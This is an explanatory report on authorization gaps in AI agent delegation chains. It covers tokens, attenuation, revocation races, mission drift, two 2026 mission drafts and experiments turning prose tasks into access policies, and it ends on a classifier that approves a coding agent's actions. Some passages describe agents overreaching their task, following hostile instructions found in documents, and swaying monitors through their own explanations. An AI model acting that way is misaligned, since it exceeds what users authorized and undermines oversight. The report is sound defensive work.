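# Open gaps in AI agent delegation chains: provable attenuation, runtime revocation and mission drift

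## What is a delegation chain, and where can it fail?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task by choosing and calling tools, for example to search a database, edit a file or place an order. Agents often hand parts of a task to other agents, which may hand parts on again. A delegation chain is the resulting sequence from a person, through one or more agents, to the tool or service that finally acts. The security problem is mostly at the end of the chain, where a payment system, for example, has to accept or refuse a request from a program that the person who started the task has never dealt with and may not know exists.

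Businesses already run chains like this. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes firms in finance, healthcare and corporate IT whose agents start sub-agents and act across company boundaries without continuous human supervision. The supply of tools has grown too. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. A rising share of these tools take actions rather than only look things up.

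In April 2026, Karl McGuinness, who drafts standards for online authorization, described a short hypothetical chain that shows most of what can go wrong. A user approves the task "coordinate vendor onboarding for the Q3 contract". The coordinating agent gives a sub-task to a procurement agent, which gives part of it to a financial reconciliation agent. That agent ends up acting on live payment systems, which the user never had in mind. Every step is ordinary, but a hypothetical example is not evidence of how often this happens.

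### Principals, tokens and servers

Security engineers use the word principal for any party whose authority a system can represent, limit and audit. Surapani and colleagues identify five kinds in an agent system: the human user, the operator that deploys and configures the agents, the orchestrator agent that plans the work, the sub-agents, and the tool endpoints. In the onboarding example, these are the user, the user's company, the coordinating agent, the procurement and reconciliation agents, and the payment service. Authority means what an agent is entitled to do on someone's behalf, and it has to come from a person or an institution. Bucci and Lu write in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, that "No automated system generates authority of its own".

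An agent shows its authority to a service by presenting a token, a small and usually signed bundle of data. A typical token specifies which person the agent is acting for, which service the token is meant for, what it permits and when it expires. The authorization server checks consent and policy, then issues the token. The resource server, such as the payment service in the example, holds the data or performs the action, and it accepts or refuses the token. Most of this system comes from OAuth, the standard used when people allow one app to read their calendar in another.

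The permissions are scopes, short strings such as `files.read` or `payments.write`. Each service decides what its scopes mean, as Jones, Nadalin and colleagues state in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the standard for trading one token for another. Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope such as `files.read` does not record why the agent is reading, which documents it needs, who may receive the contents, how many times it may use the permission, or that the permission should lapse when the task ends.

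### Acting as the user, or for the user

A token can let an agent act for a user through either impersonation or delegation. Under impersonation, the token identifies only the user, so the service cannot tell the agent from the user within the limits of that token. If the reconciliation agent pays a supplier this way, the payment log shows that the user paid. A delegation token lists both a subject, on whose behalf the action happens, and an actor, which performs it. The log can then show that the reconciliation agent paid on the user's behalf. Jones and colleagues let each authorization server decide whether to issue delegation tokens.

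Many organizations do not yet give agents their own identities. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from NIST, the US standards agency, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo write that people commonly share their personal and work credentials with agents, and warn that this leaves gaps in accountability. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as principals in their own right. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are fixed secrets that work for anyone who holds them, and the rest let agents inherit a human's credentials. With shared keys or inherited credentials, it would be hard even to establish which agent in the onboarding chain made the payment.

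Delegated tokens put the agent's name on the record. Whether the agent was entitled to do what it did is another matter, and it helps to keep four questions apart:

| | Question | Answer for the payment request |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who is making this request? | The reconciliation agent |
| Access | May this request go through now? | Yes: the token is valid and its scope covers payments |
| Delegation | On whose behalf does the agent act, and who passed it the work? | The user's; the procurement agent passed it on |
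| Authority | What is the agent entitled to do for that person, and does the entitlement still hold? | Unclear: nobody wrote down whether onboarding includes payments |

Only the last row involves time. Surapani and colleagues note that a token can still be valid after the task has finished. If the onboarding ends on Tuesday and the token expires on Friday, the agent keeps its access for three days with no task to justify it.

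An agent's ability to do something is also distinct from its authority to do it. The reconciliation agent can make payments because somebody connected it to the payment system, perhaps for another job. Bucci and Lu argue that where explicit checks are missing or patchy, this distinction disappears and software acts up to the limit of what it can do. Rules about delegated authority were developed for people, who can interpret an ambiguous instruction, seek clarification or decline. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), developers generally do not train language models to question the authority behind a prompt, so an agent is likely to treat a request from the agent above it as already approved.

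### From the approval to the payment

Suppose the user approves the onboarding task on a screen, and the authorization server issues the coordinating agent a token with scopes for vendor records, contract files and the finance system. Recent proposals call the approved task a mission and treat it as a record that outlives the individual tokens issued for it. The agent receives only one sentence and a few scopes, without the user's understanding that onboarding means collecting the tax forms, checking the references, opening an account in the purchasing system, and not paying anyone yet.

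Limits can be lost at this point even when the user spelled them out. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, November 2026) describes a user who permits an assistant to send one particular summary only to Alice. The policy records both limits correctly, but the system then issues a credential that grants general permission to send mail. The mail service receives only that credential, so it can accept the credential as valid and still deliver the wrong thing to the wrong person, even though no component has malfunctioned.

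Next the coordinating agent briefs the procurement agent with a summary, perhaps "set this supplier up in purchasing", and the authorization server exchanges the first token for a new one. Surapani and colleagues observe that each hop can compress, transform or lose context. Here the summary omits the reference to the Q3 contract, and so any hint of how much the user intended to buy.

Each new token in the chain should carry no more authority than the one before it, and usually less. Engineers call this attenuation. The token exchange standard permits a narrower token at each step but does not require one. It also permits a record of the agents so far, which people can easily mistake for a limit on authority. *Bounded Agents* (Xabier Muruaga, 2026) points out that a token can list every party in a chain while nothing in the infrastructure computes or enforces a reduction in authority from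 one party to the next.

The procurement agent then asks the reconciliation agent to match the supplier's invoices against the payment ledger and clear any differences. "Clear" could mean flagging them for a person or settling them. The accompanying token is valid at the payment service, and it may list the coordinating and procurement agents as earlier actors. Jones and colleagues label earlier actors "informational only" and forbid services to consider them when deciding on access. The list may also arrive in an unusable form, because existing OAuth specifications offer no consistent way to represent delegated actors across token types, as McGuinness notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (2026).

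*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026), a study of a protocol that lets independently built agents work together, distinguishes two things that a participant further down the chain has to verify: the current request and the authority inherited from earlier hops. The payment service can check that the request has a genuine signature, an unexpired token and a scope that covers payments. But it has at best a list of names for checking the inherited authority, so it approves the payment because the request is valid. Surapani and colleagues describe such an action as authenticated but "semantically detached from the original authorization".

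"Chain" is a simplification. Liu, Yu and Jiang point out in *VERA* (2026) that one agent may take work from several others at once, so the real structure branches and merges. The reconciliation agent in a large company would probably also close the month's books for the accounts department, and its access to payments might come from there.

### Four gaps

The onboarding chain can fail in four separate places:

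1. The approved task is prose, so from the moment of approval the authorization server and the payment service have no common test for whether a payment belongs to "vendor onboarding".
2. Nobody can prove that authority only shrinks along the chain: after the two hand-offs, the payment service cannot verify that the reconciliation agent's power over payments is a part of what the coordinating agent held.
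3. Withdrawing authority does not stop work already under way, so if the user cancels the task just after the reconciliation agent has submitted a batch of payments, the batch may still go out.
4. An agent can leave its task while every request it makes is permitted, a failure known as mission drift, which appears at no single hop but over the whole run, as paperwork for a new supplier turns by small steps into moving money.

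The gaps are connected. For example, without a statement of the task that software can check, there is no definite standard for measuring a sub-agent's share. But closing one gap would not close the others, since even a perfect record of authority shrinking along the chain would not stop a payment already in the queue.

McGuinness listed these problems together in his April 2026 review of AAuth, a draft protocol for authorizing agents that had recently added a record of the approved task. The other two of the six problems on his list were that the draft gives a mission only two states, active and terminated, with no way to pause one for review, and that a mission approved in one organization has no fixed meaning in another's systems. He thought most of the gaps reflected defensible choices about what a core protocol should try to standardize so early, and he considered the draft a real advance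 on what came before.

Later surveys still treat these problems as open. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources in September 2026, list both the representation of natural-language tasks as scopes and revocation across several hops as unsolved. They rank the problems slightly differently from McGuinness, putting enforcement at the moment of the tool call at the top, along with limits on what an agent can piece together from reads that are each allowed. In November, Zhou and Zhang's list of open challenges still included how to preserve approval limits when agents summarize and delegate, and how to handle pending actions when a user withdraws a grant. They point out that revoking an agent's credential does not by itself cancel a request the agent has already submitted. Bucci and Lu go further and call the race between revocation and action unavoidable.

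The sources agree less on what kind of problem this is. Fisher and Galluzzo see mostly old faults, such as shared credentials, long-lived keys and overly broad access, in a new setting, and they expect solutions to build on existing standards. Otsuka and colleagues think the gaps are structural and that more engineering effort alone will not close them. The two groups disagree partly because they are looking at different rows of the table above. NIST's advice is strongest on identity and access, where standards are mature, while Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying a chain of several hops. A company that fully followed the NIST advice would know which agent had paid the supplier, and its tokens would be short-lived and narrow. It would still have to decide what "vendor onboarding" allows, and get the payment service to apply the same decision.

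## Does a task approved in plain words define what an agent may do?

Two draft standards from 2026 treat the approved task differently. In AAuth, which Dick Hardt designed from scratch for agents, the task stays in prose, and a server acting for the user judges new requests against it. In Mission-Bound OAuth, which Karl McGuinness built on top of the existing OAuth standard, the authorization server converts the task into a list of permissions, which the user then approves. Both are individual drafts that have already changed a good deal and can still change.

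### AAuth: the task stays in prose

An AAuth user chooses a person server, a service that handles consent for the user and keeps a record of what the user's agents do. Hardt (2026), in *AAuth Protocol*, illustrates a mission with a holiday booking:

1. The agent sends the person server a description of what it intends to do, written in Markdown (plain text with simple formatting). Here it proposes to plan and book a trip to Japan for two adults, on a budget of "around $5k", and to propose an itinerary before booking. It may add a list of tools and a list of services it expects to use.
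2. The user can question the agent through the person server, and the user or the server can rewrite the description. The approved text may therefore differ from the proposal.
3. The person server stores the approved mission and computes its SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint that would come out differently if anyone altered a single character.
4. When the agent needs a service, it asks the person server for a token that identifies the user, and gives the mission's hash. The hash goes into that token. The service copies it into a signed statement of the access the agent needs, which the agent takes back to the person server.
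5. The person server compares the request with the description, the agent's stated reason and the log of what the agent has already done under the mission. If the request seems to fit, the agent gets a token for the service.

The service receives the hash and a set of scopes, but not the description, and it enforces the scopes. Hardt deliberately withheld the description because the other parties lack the context to interpret the mission. Sending them the text would leak private information and give the false impression that they were enforcing it.

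A party that Hardt calls the supervisor makes the judgement in the last step. The supervisor is the user by default, but it can also be software applying rules of thumb or another AI agent applying a company's policy. Hardt standardizes the information the supervisor receives, but not how the supervisor decides. Two person servers could therefore give opposite answers about the same request and both comply with the protocol.

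Mission checks also miss some of what an agent does. AAuth has five ways for an agent to get access. In two of them, the service relies on the agent's identity or runs its own login, so the person server doesn't compare the request with the mission. In the other three, the person server makes that comparison when it issues a token, but the agent's calls then go straight to the service until it needs a new token.

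The mission layer has changed during the year. Hardt's *AAuth Mission* (2026), an April draft, put missions in an optional add-on run by a "Mission Authority". By June, Hardt's main protocol had a chapter on missions, and the agent sent a dedicated header with each request containing the mission's hash and the address of the approving server. The September version drops the header and the separate approver field. Signed tokens now contain the hash and identify the person server, which is always the approver. As a result, a service can no longer quietly remove the mission and present the request as unrelated to any task, because the person server checks the service's statement against the token the service received.

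### Mission-Bound OAuth: the task becomes an authority set

OAuth already has a format for detailed permissions, called Rich Authorization Requests. McGuinness's objection, in *Mission-Bound OAuth Profile*, is that the format carries authority but no task. His design keeps the format and adds a record of the task above it. The current version is McGuinness (2026), in *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0*, from July, and it works like this:

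1. The agent submits a structured intent with a goal in ordinary language, a list of the services it needs and an expiry date. It may add limits in prose, criteria for success and a concrete proposal for the permissions it wants.
2. The authorization server treats all of this as untrusted and derives an authority set from it. Each entry covers one service, the permitted actions and any limits on them, such as a maximum amount.
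3. The user sees the authority set and consents to that. The goal appears only as context, and a consent screen that displayed the goal alone would break the rules.
4. The server records the mission and computes one hash over the intent and another over the authority set.
5. Each token the agent later obtains carries some or all of the permissions in the set, the mission's identifier and the hash of the full set. The resource server can enforce the permissions from the token, without contacting anybody.

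A subset rule holds the design together. Write R for the services that an entry covers, P for its permitted actions and C for its limits. An entry A in a token is a subset of an approved entry B when:

- R(A) ⊆ R(B);
- P(A) ⊆ P(B);
- every limit in C(B) also appears in C(A), with a value at least as strict.

Suppose the approved mission lets an agent write to the accounts with a ceiling of $500 per entry. A token with a $200 ceiling passes the test, but one with a $600 ceiling fails. A token with no ceiling also fails, because a missing limit counts as the broadest possible value. So does one with a €100 ceiling, because the test doesn't include currency conversion. The authorization server must refuse to issue any token that fails. If the agent needs more authority, the user has to approve a new mission.

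The resource server must also refuse a request if the token contains a limit it does not understand or cannot enforce, because ignoring the limit would widen the permission. This protection works only if the service has been upgraded to check such limits. An older service that reads only OAuth scopes would treat the token as a general permission to write to the accounts and would not enforce the $500 limit.

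Most of the changes between versions were cuts. *Mission-Bound OAuth*, an earlier proposal, set out the whole architecture so that OAuth specialists could react to it. The June version, *Mission-Bound OAuth Profile*, still included a way to carry a mission from one authorization server to another. In July McGuinness moved that part to a separate document and limited the core to what one organization can implement on its own.

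### The same task in both forms

McGuinness's worked example resembles the job of the reconciliation agent in the onboarding chain. The left column below shows the task as a person would read it, and the right column what the authorization server derived from it.

| The task in prose | The authority set |
|---|---|
| "Reconcile Q3 invoices and post adjustments under $500." | Two entries for the company's accounting system |
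| Read only invoices issued in the third quarter of 2026 | `invoices.read`, for invoices issued from 1 July to 30 September 2026, in UTC |
| Post only journal entries under $500 | `journal-entries.write`, up to 500.00 US dollars |
| The task is complete when every Q3 invoice is reconciled and every adjustment refers to a source invoice | No counterpart |

Here are four requests the agent might make:

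| Request | Does the prose allow it? | Does the authority set allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice issued on 14 August | Yes | Yes |
| Post an adjustment of $1,200 | No | No |
| Read an invoice issued in California at 6 p.m. on 30 September | Yes | No: it was already 1 October in UTC |
| Post a $400 adjustment that refers to no invoice | No | Yes |

Any sensible reader of the prose would reach the same decision as the software on the first two requests. The third is a nuisance because the agent misses an invoice and someone has to find out why. The fourth is worse because the user wrote that each adjustment should refer to an invoice, but McGuinness lets success criteria inform only the user and the auditor, and they must not widen or restrict what the agent can do. The accounting system would therefore accept the entry.

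The example contains an even smaller slip. "Under $500" in the task became "up to 500.00" in the authority set, which therefore allows an adjustment of exactly $500 that the task excludes. A one-cent difference matters little here, but few people would notice it on a consent screen, and the same kind of slip could matter more in a limit on who receives a file. The ceiling also applies to each entry separately, so an agent could make a $4,990 correction as ten entries of $499, and each would pass. The July draft has no running totals; McGuinness leaves them to an experimental companion document.

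The structured form does provide agreement between systems. McGuinness defines five common limits: a maximum amount, an earliest and a latest issue date, a customer organization (a "tenant") and a recipient's internet domain. For each, he specifies how software compares two values, so that "500" and "500.00" count as equal and two time stamps for the same instant match. Any two systems that implement these definitions should give the same answers in the right-hand column, even the undesirable ones, while the answers in the middle column depend on who is reading.

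The Japan trip is harder to express as limits. None of the five common ones can capture "propose an itinerary before booking", which is a condition on the order of events. "Around $5k" would have to become a number, and somebody would have to decide whether $5,200 is still around $5,000. A person server can ask the user.

### Which text, and which actions

McGuinness distinguishes correlation, showing that an action was linked to an approved mission, from containment, showing that the mission allowed the action. If the token for the payment in the onboarding chain carries the hash of the vendor onboarding mission, an auditor can trace the payment to that mission, find the agent that owned it and read what the user approved. But the auditor can't tell from the hash whether onboarding a vendor includes paying one.

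AAuth is good at correlation, meaning that it links tokens to the text of a mission. Hardt chose a hash over an arbitrary reference number because a reference number would let the person server attach different text to the mission afterwards. Anyone who holds the mission can recompute the hash and confirm that the tokens point to that text. But the hash is computed from the text's bytes, without interpreting what they mean. "Pay the supplier" and "do not pay the supplier" both have valid hashes, and neither hash helps a service decide whether to allow a payment.

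Since September the hash has not covered everything the user agreed to. When the work changes, the agent can send the person server an update, such as a proposal to use a nearby hotel because the original is full. The server may accept the update itself or ask the user. An accepted update can broaden the work, but the mission keeps its hash and existing tokens stay valid. Each update gets its own hash, so a careful auditor can reconstruct the sequence, and Hardt requires auditors to read the updates along with the original. A service that receives the mission's hash in a token cannot determine whether the mission has since been broadened.

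The hashes in Mission-Bound OAuth have similar limits. The authority-set hash commits the server to the exact permissions the user saw. It does not identify a mission, because two missions with identical permissions share the same hash. It also cannot be used to verify a narrowed token, because the hash of a subset differs from the hash of the full set. A service that received only the `invoices.read` entry could not recompute the hash and would have to treat it as a reference for later audit. The subset rule and the agreed meaning of the terms keep a narrowed token within the approved permissions, while the hash only fixes the set of permissions that the token is compared against.

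Mission-Bound OAuth can show that a request lies within the approved authority set. McGuinness says his draft does not try to determine whether the request also serves the approved task. It can therefore show that the $400 adjustment is within the authority set, but not whether it serves the task.

### Tool lists and resource vocabularies

An AAuth mission can include a list of approved tools, but Hardt says nothing in the protocol enforces it. Tools run inside the agent's own software, where no other party can watch them. The list only records what the user agreed to, so that an auditor can notice departures later. In his example, the user approves tools for web search and reading but not the two booking tools in the proposal, although the approved description still includes booking the trip. The agent is then supposed to ask permission for each booking.

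Even an enforced list would let an agent call `post_adjustment` without specifying whose books it may adjust, by how much, or at what stage of the task. McGuinness's draft represents a tool as an ordinary entry in the authority set, with the tool's provider as the service, its name as the action, and limits on its inputs. `post_adjustment` can then be capped at $500, and `send_message` can be restricted to addresses within the company. These limits are fairly crude because the draft has no general way to compare one tool's permitted inputs with another's, such as a list of five allowed recipients with a list of three.

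Hardt's companion draft, Rich Resource Requests (R3), lets each service publish a precise description of its operations in an existing format, such as OpenAPI for web services or the Model Context Protocol for agent tools. The server that issues the token chooses among those operations, and the token lists which ones it grants outright and which ones require somebody to check the inputs on each call. In the onboarding chain, the person server would no longer have to weigh "coordinate vendor onboarding" against a vague scope such as `finance.write`. If the finance system listed opening a supplier account and releasing a payment as separate operations, the person server could grant only the first.

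That improves on coarse scopes, but R3 makes only the operations precise and leaves the mission as a paragraph of Markdown. Each person server still determines which operations that paragraph covers, and nothing in R3 rules out treating the release of a deposit as a normal part of onboarding.

### Why keep the prose?

Hardt first argues that an agent finds services as it works and may need a new permission long after the user has left. The developer of an ordinary program, by contrast, knows which services it will call, and can register with them and set the scopes before the first request. A list of an agent's permissions drawn up at the start would tend to be either too short, so the agent keeps stopping, or padded with permissions it might need.

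He also thinks that no fixed rule can answer some questions. Software can check whether an agent holds a scope for reading data, but whether a $10,000 flight is reasonable for a weekend trip depends on the trip and the traveller. AAuth uses fixed rules, set in scopes and each service's policies, for the first kind of question and missions for the second. A mission can only further restrict what those rules allow.

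Rich Authorization Requests need the client and the server to agree on the structure of each type of permission. Hardt grants that this works within a single service, but says the number of combinations explodes across many. User-Managed Access, an earlier standard for sharing access between organizations, stalled because the parties could not agree on what the permissions meant. McGuinness accepts part of this argument. He has written that people can standardize a compact mission object with a readable description today, but not a universal language for authority, at least until real deployments show what it would need to contain.

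The historical argument is strong against one language for everything, but weaker against a shared vocabulary for a particular line of business, where the parties already deal with the same few kinds of record. Prose also requires somebody to make contextual judgements, a drawback that Hardt's examples play down. If the person server asks the user about every unusual request, the user will have many requests to review. If it asks a model instead, the first agent's limits depend on that model's judgement, which is based partly on a justification the agent wrote itself.

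McGuinness argues for a structured mission because it allows others to show that a server made a mistake. Each service interprets OAuth scopes for itself, and a mission written in prose has the same weakness on a larger scale. If the mission has a definite boundary, an auditor or a business partner can demonstrate that a server was wrong to allow a request beyond it. Without that boundary, they can say only that the server is more permissive than others. This matters most when two companies share a task, because both can recognize the same hash of a prose mission yet have no shared basis for refusing the same payment.

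Structure also gives some protection against manipulation. Agents read web pages and documents that may contain hostile instructions. McGuinness's design fixes the authority at approval, so nothing the agent reads later can enlarge it without a new approval. An AAuth agent that follows a hostile instruction can still give the supervisor a plausible reason, or propose an update. A careful supervisor may well refuse, but the outcome depends on the supervisor.

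For open-ended tasks, he proposes limits that hold whatever the agent finds. An agent asked to reconcile a customer's ledger cannot list the invoices in advance, but the server can require that every invoice belong to that customer, that every change stay below a set limit and that the agent have read-only access to everything else. Such limits suit this task better than planning a holiday, where the agent may discover halfway through that it needs a service nobody had thought of.

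### Who writes the authority set?

The structured design still requires a difficult step, translating a task like "reconcile Q3 invoices" into a permission like `invoices.read`. McGuinness standardizes the format of the resulting authority set but deliberately not the method of deriving it, so different authorization servers may derive different sets from the same intent. He considers this right because the set reflects the policy of the organization that owns the service, just as two companies may give different access to people with the same job title.

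A server can derive permissions from an approved task in two ways. In the first, the agent proposes concrete permissions and the server narrows them. The same proposal under the same version of the server's policy must always give the same result, so that an auditor can repeat the derivation. In the second, the server generates the permissions from free text, possibly with a language model. McGuinness permits this but calls it the least portable option and advises against it where several vendors need to agree. A server that works this way should disclose that its results can vary and keep the inputs for later review.

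The first way is clearly safer, but it partly moves the problem to the agent, or some program in front of it, which now has to turn the user's words into a proposal. McGuinness leaves that step outside his draft too. *Open World OAuth Still Needs Mission Shaping* calls this difficulty "mission shaping", meaning getting from an approved intention to properly bounded requests across tools and organizations the agent has never encountered. Researchers have started to measure how often software gets this translation right, and the next section covers their results.

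A bad derivation can also be hard to catch. The authorization server must keep to the services listed in the intent and to any permissions the agent proposes. Beyond that, McGuinness only recommends that the result be faithful to the goal. Suppose the agent proposes nothing and the server turns "reconcile invoices" into `invoices.*`, which covers every invoice action the service defines, perhaps including deletion. The hash over this set would be valid, every token would be a proper subset of it, and the accounting system would be right to accept a request to delete an invoice.

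The main safeguard is the user, who sees the permissions before approving them. McGuinness requires the consent screen to present `invoices.*` as a broad permission. He also asks servers to map tasks to actions explicitly where they can, and to record which version of their policy they applied. These measures are sensible, but they rely on a person noticing one overly broad permission, possibly in a long technical list. The user in the onboarding chain understood "vendor onboarding" very well but may not know what `ledger.entries.settle` does.

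McGuinness also questions whether missions should be built on OAuth at all, in the critique that ends his *Mission-Bound OAuth* series. He has called AAuth a cleaner base for agents, partly because a central server in AAuth takes part in each hand-off and can apply the mission there, whereas OAuth's token exchange does not tie its chain to a mission record. Hardt similarly objects that under OAuth, programs are expected to register with each server before using it, which suits agents badly when they find new services during a task.

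These doubts are mostly about how permissions are passed along, and an authority set does not depend on OAuth. Hardt allows a person server to add fields to an approved mission, and one of those fields, which the mission's hash would cover, could be an authority set. The user would then approve a description and a list of permissions together. The services could enforce the list, and the person server could keep judging whatever can't be written as a list. McGuinness's series includes a mapping of his model onto AAuth, and the July draft leaves a version that works on any protocol as future work.

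### What would close the gap

The first requirement is an authority model that different organizations can check in the same way. McGuinness's format and subset rule provide the structure for one, and his five common limits provide some of the shared terms. The weak point is actions, because in his design an action's name has meaning only at the service that defines it. Software therefore can't tell whether `invoices.read` at one company and `billing.view` at another are the same permission. Services would have to publish what their actions mean, as R3 proposes, and those in the same line of business would have to agree on common names.

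Even with common names, each server could define a task differently. McGuinness suggests a registry of standard task types, each with a template for its authority set, so that two vendors would derive comparable permissions for the same job. He has not written the registry, and presents it as an option for industries that want it. A template for vendor onboarding might list reading the contract, collecting tax forms and opening a supplier account. Because an authority set permits only what it lists, the agent could not make payments. A company that wanted its agent to pay deposits would have to add that entry, and the user would see it.

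Templates seem most promising for work that many companies do in similar ways, such as onboarding suppliers or reconciling invoices. They will do little for the trip to Japan. Developing them also requires experience that hardly exists yet, since the AAuth implementations for .NET, Python and Java that Hardt lists are all still exploratory. A fair first trial would give two vendors' authorization servers the same onboarding task, have each derive its authority set independently, and check whether both payment services refuse the reconciliation agent.

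## How reliably can software turn prose into limits?

Software can turn a task such as "coordinate vendor onboarding" into limits at two points. It can compile the task into formal rules before the agent starts, as the authorization server does in Mission-Bound OAuth. Or a model can compare each action with the task while the agent works, as an AAuth person server might. Compilation is fairly accurate when the request spells out its limits. In the one experiment that recorded whether errors gave too much or too little access, most gave too much. Models that check each action rarely interrupt ordinary work, but they miss 6% to 70% of the actions they should stop, depending on the test.

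### Compiling the task before the run

In *Position*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) argued for compilation as part of a wider scheme. A user would give an agent a signed credential, built on OAuth and the related login standard OpenID Connect, that identifies both of them and lists what the agent may do. The user would state the permissions in ordinary language, and software would translate them into detailed access rules that an auditor can inspect. One of their examples is buying a flight. The user could put card details in the prompt and ask the agent to keep to a budget, but the agent could then ignore the budget. In their scheme, the booking service stores the card and enforces a spending limit. The paper offers an argument and a roadmap, and the scheme depends on the software translating the permissions accurately.

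The simplest experiments translate one request into one rule. Wessner, Meuser and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)*, built a test from the kind of message that reaches a university help desk. It has 50 scenarios, each in nine wordings, which makes 450 requests. A model had to work out who needs access to which service and under what conditions, and its answer counted only if it matched the expected rule exactly. Across 17 models, scores ran from 24.2% to 96.9%. These four show the pattern:

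| Model | Request gives exact identifiers | Request needs context ("our gitlab") | Request only implies the change ("gitlab is not working") |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100.0% | 96.0% | 94.7% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 98.7% | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99.3% | 86.0% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.7% | 27.3% | 9.3% |

Adding greetings or a distracting sentence to the request made no measurable difference. Scores fell when the request left details unstated, and "coordinate vendor onboarding" states almost none. Newer models would probably score higher.

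Wessner and colleagues also tested each model 100 times on a scenario in which a lab technician wants to deploy programs from his PC to a server. When the request only implied what he needed, GPT-4.1 left out the restriction to his own PC in 60 runs, which made the rule too broad. Qwen3.5 more often picked the wrong service, in 20 runs with that wording and in 73 with a more explicit one. A rule for the wrong service is both too broad and too narrow, because it allows access nobody asked for and blocks the access the technician needs. The researchers chose this scenario because at least one model kept failing it, so the failure rates don't carry over to other requests.

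Real policies have many rules that interact. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, tested whole policies in Cedar, a language from Amazon Web Services. Cedar comes with a tool that can determine whether two policies permit exactly the same requests and, if they don't, produce a request on which they differ. This let the researchers compare what policies permit rather than how they are worded. They wrote reference policies for 200 cases and had a model describe each case in prose. A second model, GPT-6-Luna, then tried to recover the policy from the prose. It matched the reference in 132 cases when it wrote the policy directly, and in 178 when it worked inside the AutoCedar system.

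AutoCedar gets there by settling what the prose means before anyone writes the policy:

1. A model maps each sentence of the requirements to the requests it governs, and asks a reviewer whether a list of permitted cases is complete if the text doesn't say.
2. The model translates each requirement into one small formal condition. The reviewer, who can be a person or another model, approves or rejects the conditions one at a time.
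3. Software combines the approved conditions into a floor, meaning requests the policy must allow, and a ceiling, meaning the most it may allow.
4. The model writes the policy. Cedar's tools check it against the floor and the ceiling, and each failure goes back to the model with an instruction to tighten or loosen the policy and, where possible, an example of a request it got wrong.

Three of the 200 runs produced no policy. Of the 197 policies that passed every check, 19 still differed from the reference: 16 were too broad, two were too narrow and one was both. Overly broad policies, the more common error here, can go unnoticed until somebody misuses them, whereas overly narrow ones usually become obvious when the agent gets stuck.

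These cases were easier than real ones because the prose, which came from structured specifications, was unusually explicit, and because both methods received the correct vocabulary of users, actions and resources. Vatsa and colleagues also tried both methods on real requirements documents from healthcare, education and conference management, where each method had to create its own vocabulary. AutoCedar's vocabulary could express 270 of 316 test requests, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. Direct generation could express 253 and decided 109 of those correctly. It did worst on the healthcare documents because its resources were too generic and its actions too broad to capture the distinctions the rules depended on.

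Rules that are too restrictive have received less study. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, compiled an agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and an 88-rule policy for medical records into Cedar. Earlier researchers had hand-coded only 23 of the 88 rules. Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded agent runs against the Cedar rules. On the benchmark's ordinary tasks, across three versions of the agent's tools, the rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to write to a record.

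That may be correct, since the two rules from the policy that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient and get confirmation before each write, and the recorded agents may not have done so. But Mondl and colleagues measured how much of the policy their rules covered, not whether an agent could still do its job, so a rule set that wrongly refused most legitimate writes could have scored just as well. They warn that developers tend to turn the protection off when policies are too narrow.

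Other systems compile for different purposes. *ARPaCCino* (2025) generates rules in Rego, another policy language, to check the configuration of computing infrastructure. Among the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey, Conseca derives limits for a particular task from context designated as trusted, and DRIFT plans a sequence of tool calls with limits on their inputs and can revise that plan during the run. A revisable plan suits open-ended work better, but each revision can introduce a new translation error.

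### What a formal checker can prove

Write P for the set of requests a policy permits, L for the floor and U for the ceiling. AutoCedar's checker proves that

L ⊆ P ⊆ U

for every possible request that the floor and ceiling cover, where ordinary testing would try only a sample. Checkers can also find conditions that contradict each other and rules that can never apply. Getting a model to write a policy that passes is now cheap and dependable. On a benchmark of 221 tasks that supplied the floor and ceiling, AutoCedar found a passing policy every time, with two different models, for less than five cents per task on average.

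The proof doesn't include I, the set of requests the person meant to allow, because nobody has written it down in a form the checker can read. If the floor contains a request outside I, every policy that passes must permit that request and is therefore too broad. A better model or more attempts at step 4 cannot help. Likewise, if I contains a request outside the ceiling, every passing policy is too narrow. All 19 of AutoCedar's mismatches arose from errors in the floors and ceilings, which the policies satisfied.

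Vatsa and colleagues give the example of a musician who shares an album online, with rules that let band members download the tracks. If the vocabulary gives each user a role such as "band member", a member of any band can download the album. The rules are consistent and the policy passes. Vatsa and colleagues point out that no later check can detect the mistake.

The reviewer therefore has to catch the errors that matter most, but Vatsa and colleagues have not yet tested their system with human reviewers. A plain-English explanation of the policy may not help as much as it seems to. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) found that language models explain access policies fluently and consistently but are much less reliable at determining whether a policy permits a particular request. A consent screen written by a model could therefore be clear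 but wrong about whether the agent may pay a supplier.

Back-translation is one partial remedy. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), software translates each extracted rule back into an English sentence, a model checks whether the original text states that rule, and doubtful rules go to a person. This can catch a rule that the text doesn't support, but not a limit the user intended and never wrote down.

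### Judging each action during the run

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally required the user's approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a replacement in which a classifier model gives most of the approvals. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no approval. For most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and starting a sub-agent, the classifier checks whether the user authorized the action. A fast first pass flags doubtful actions, and a slower second pass uses reasoning to review them.

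The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision. The classifier performed worse on overreaching actions when the explanations and tool results were left in. By contrast, the person server in the AAuth design considers the agent's stated reason for each request.

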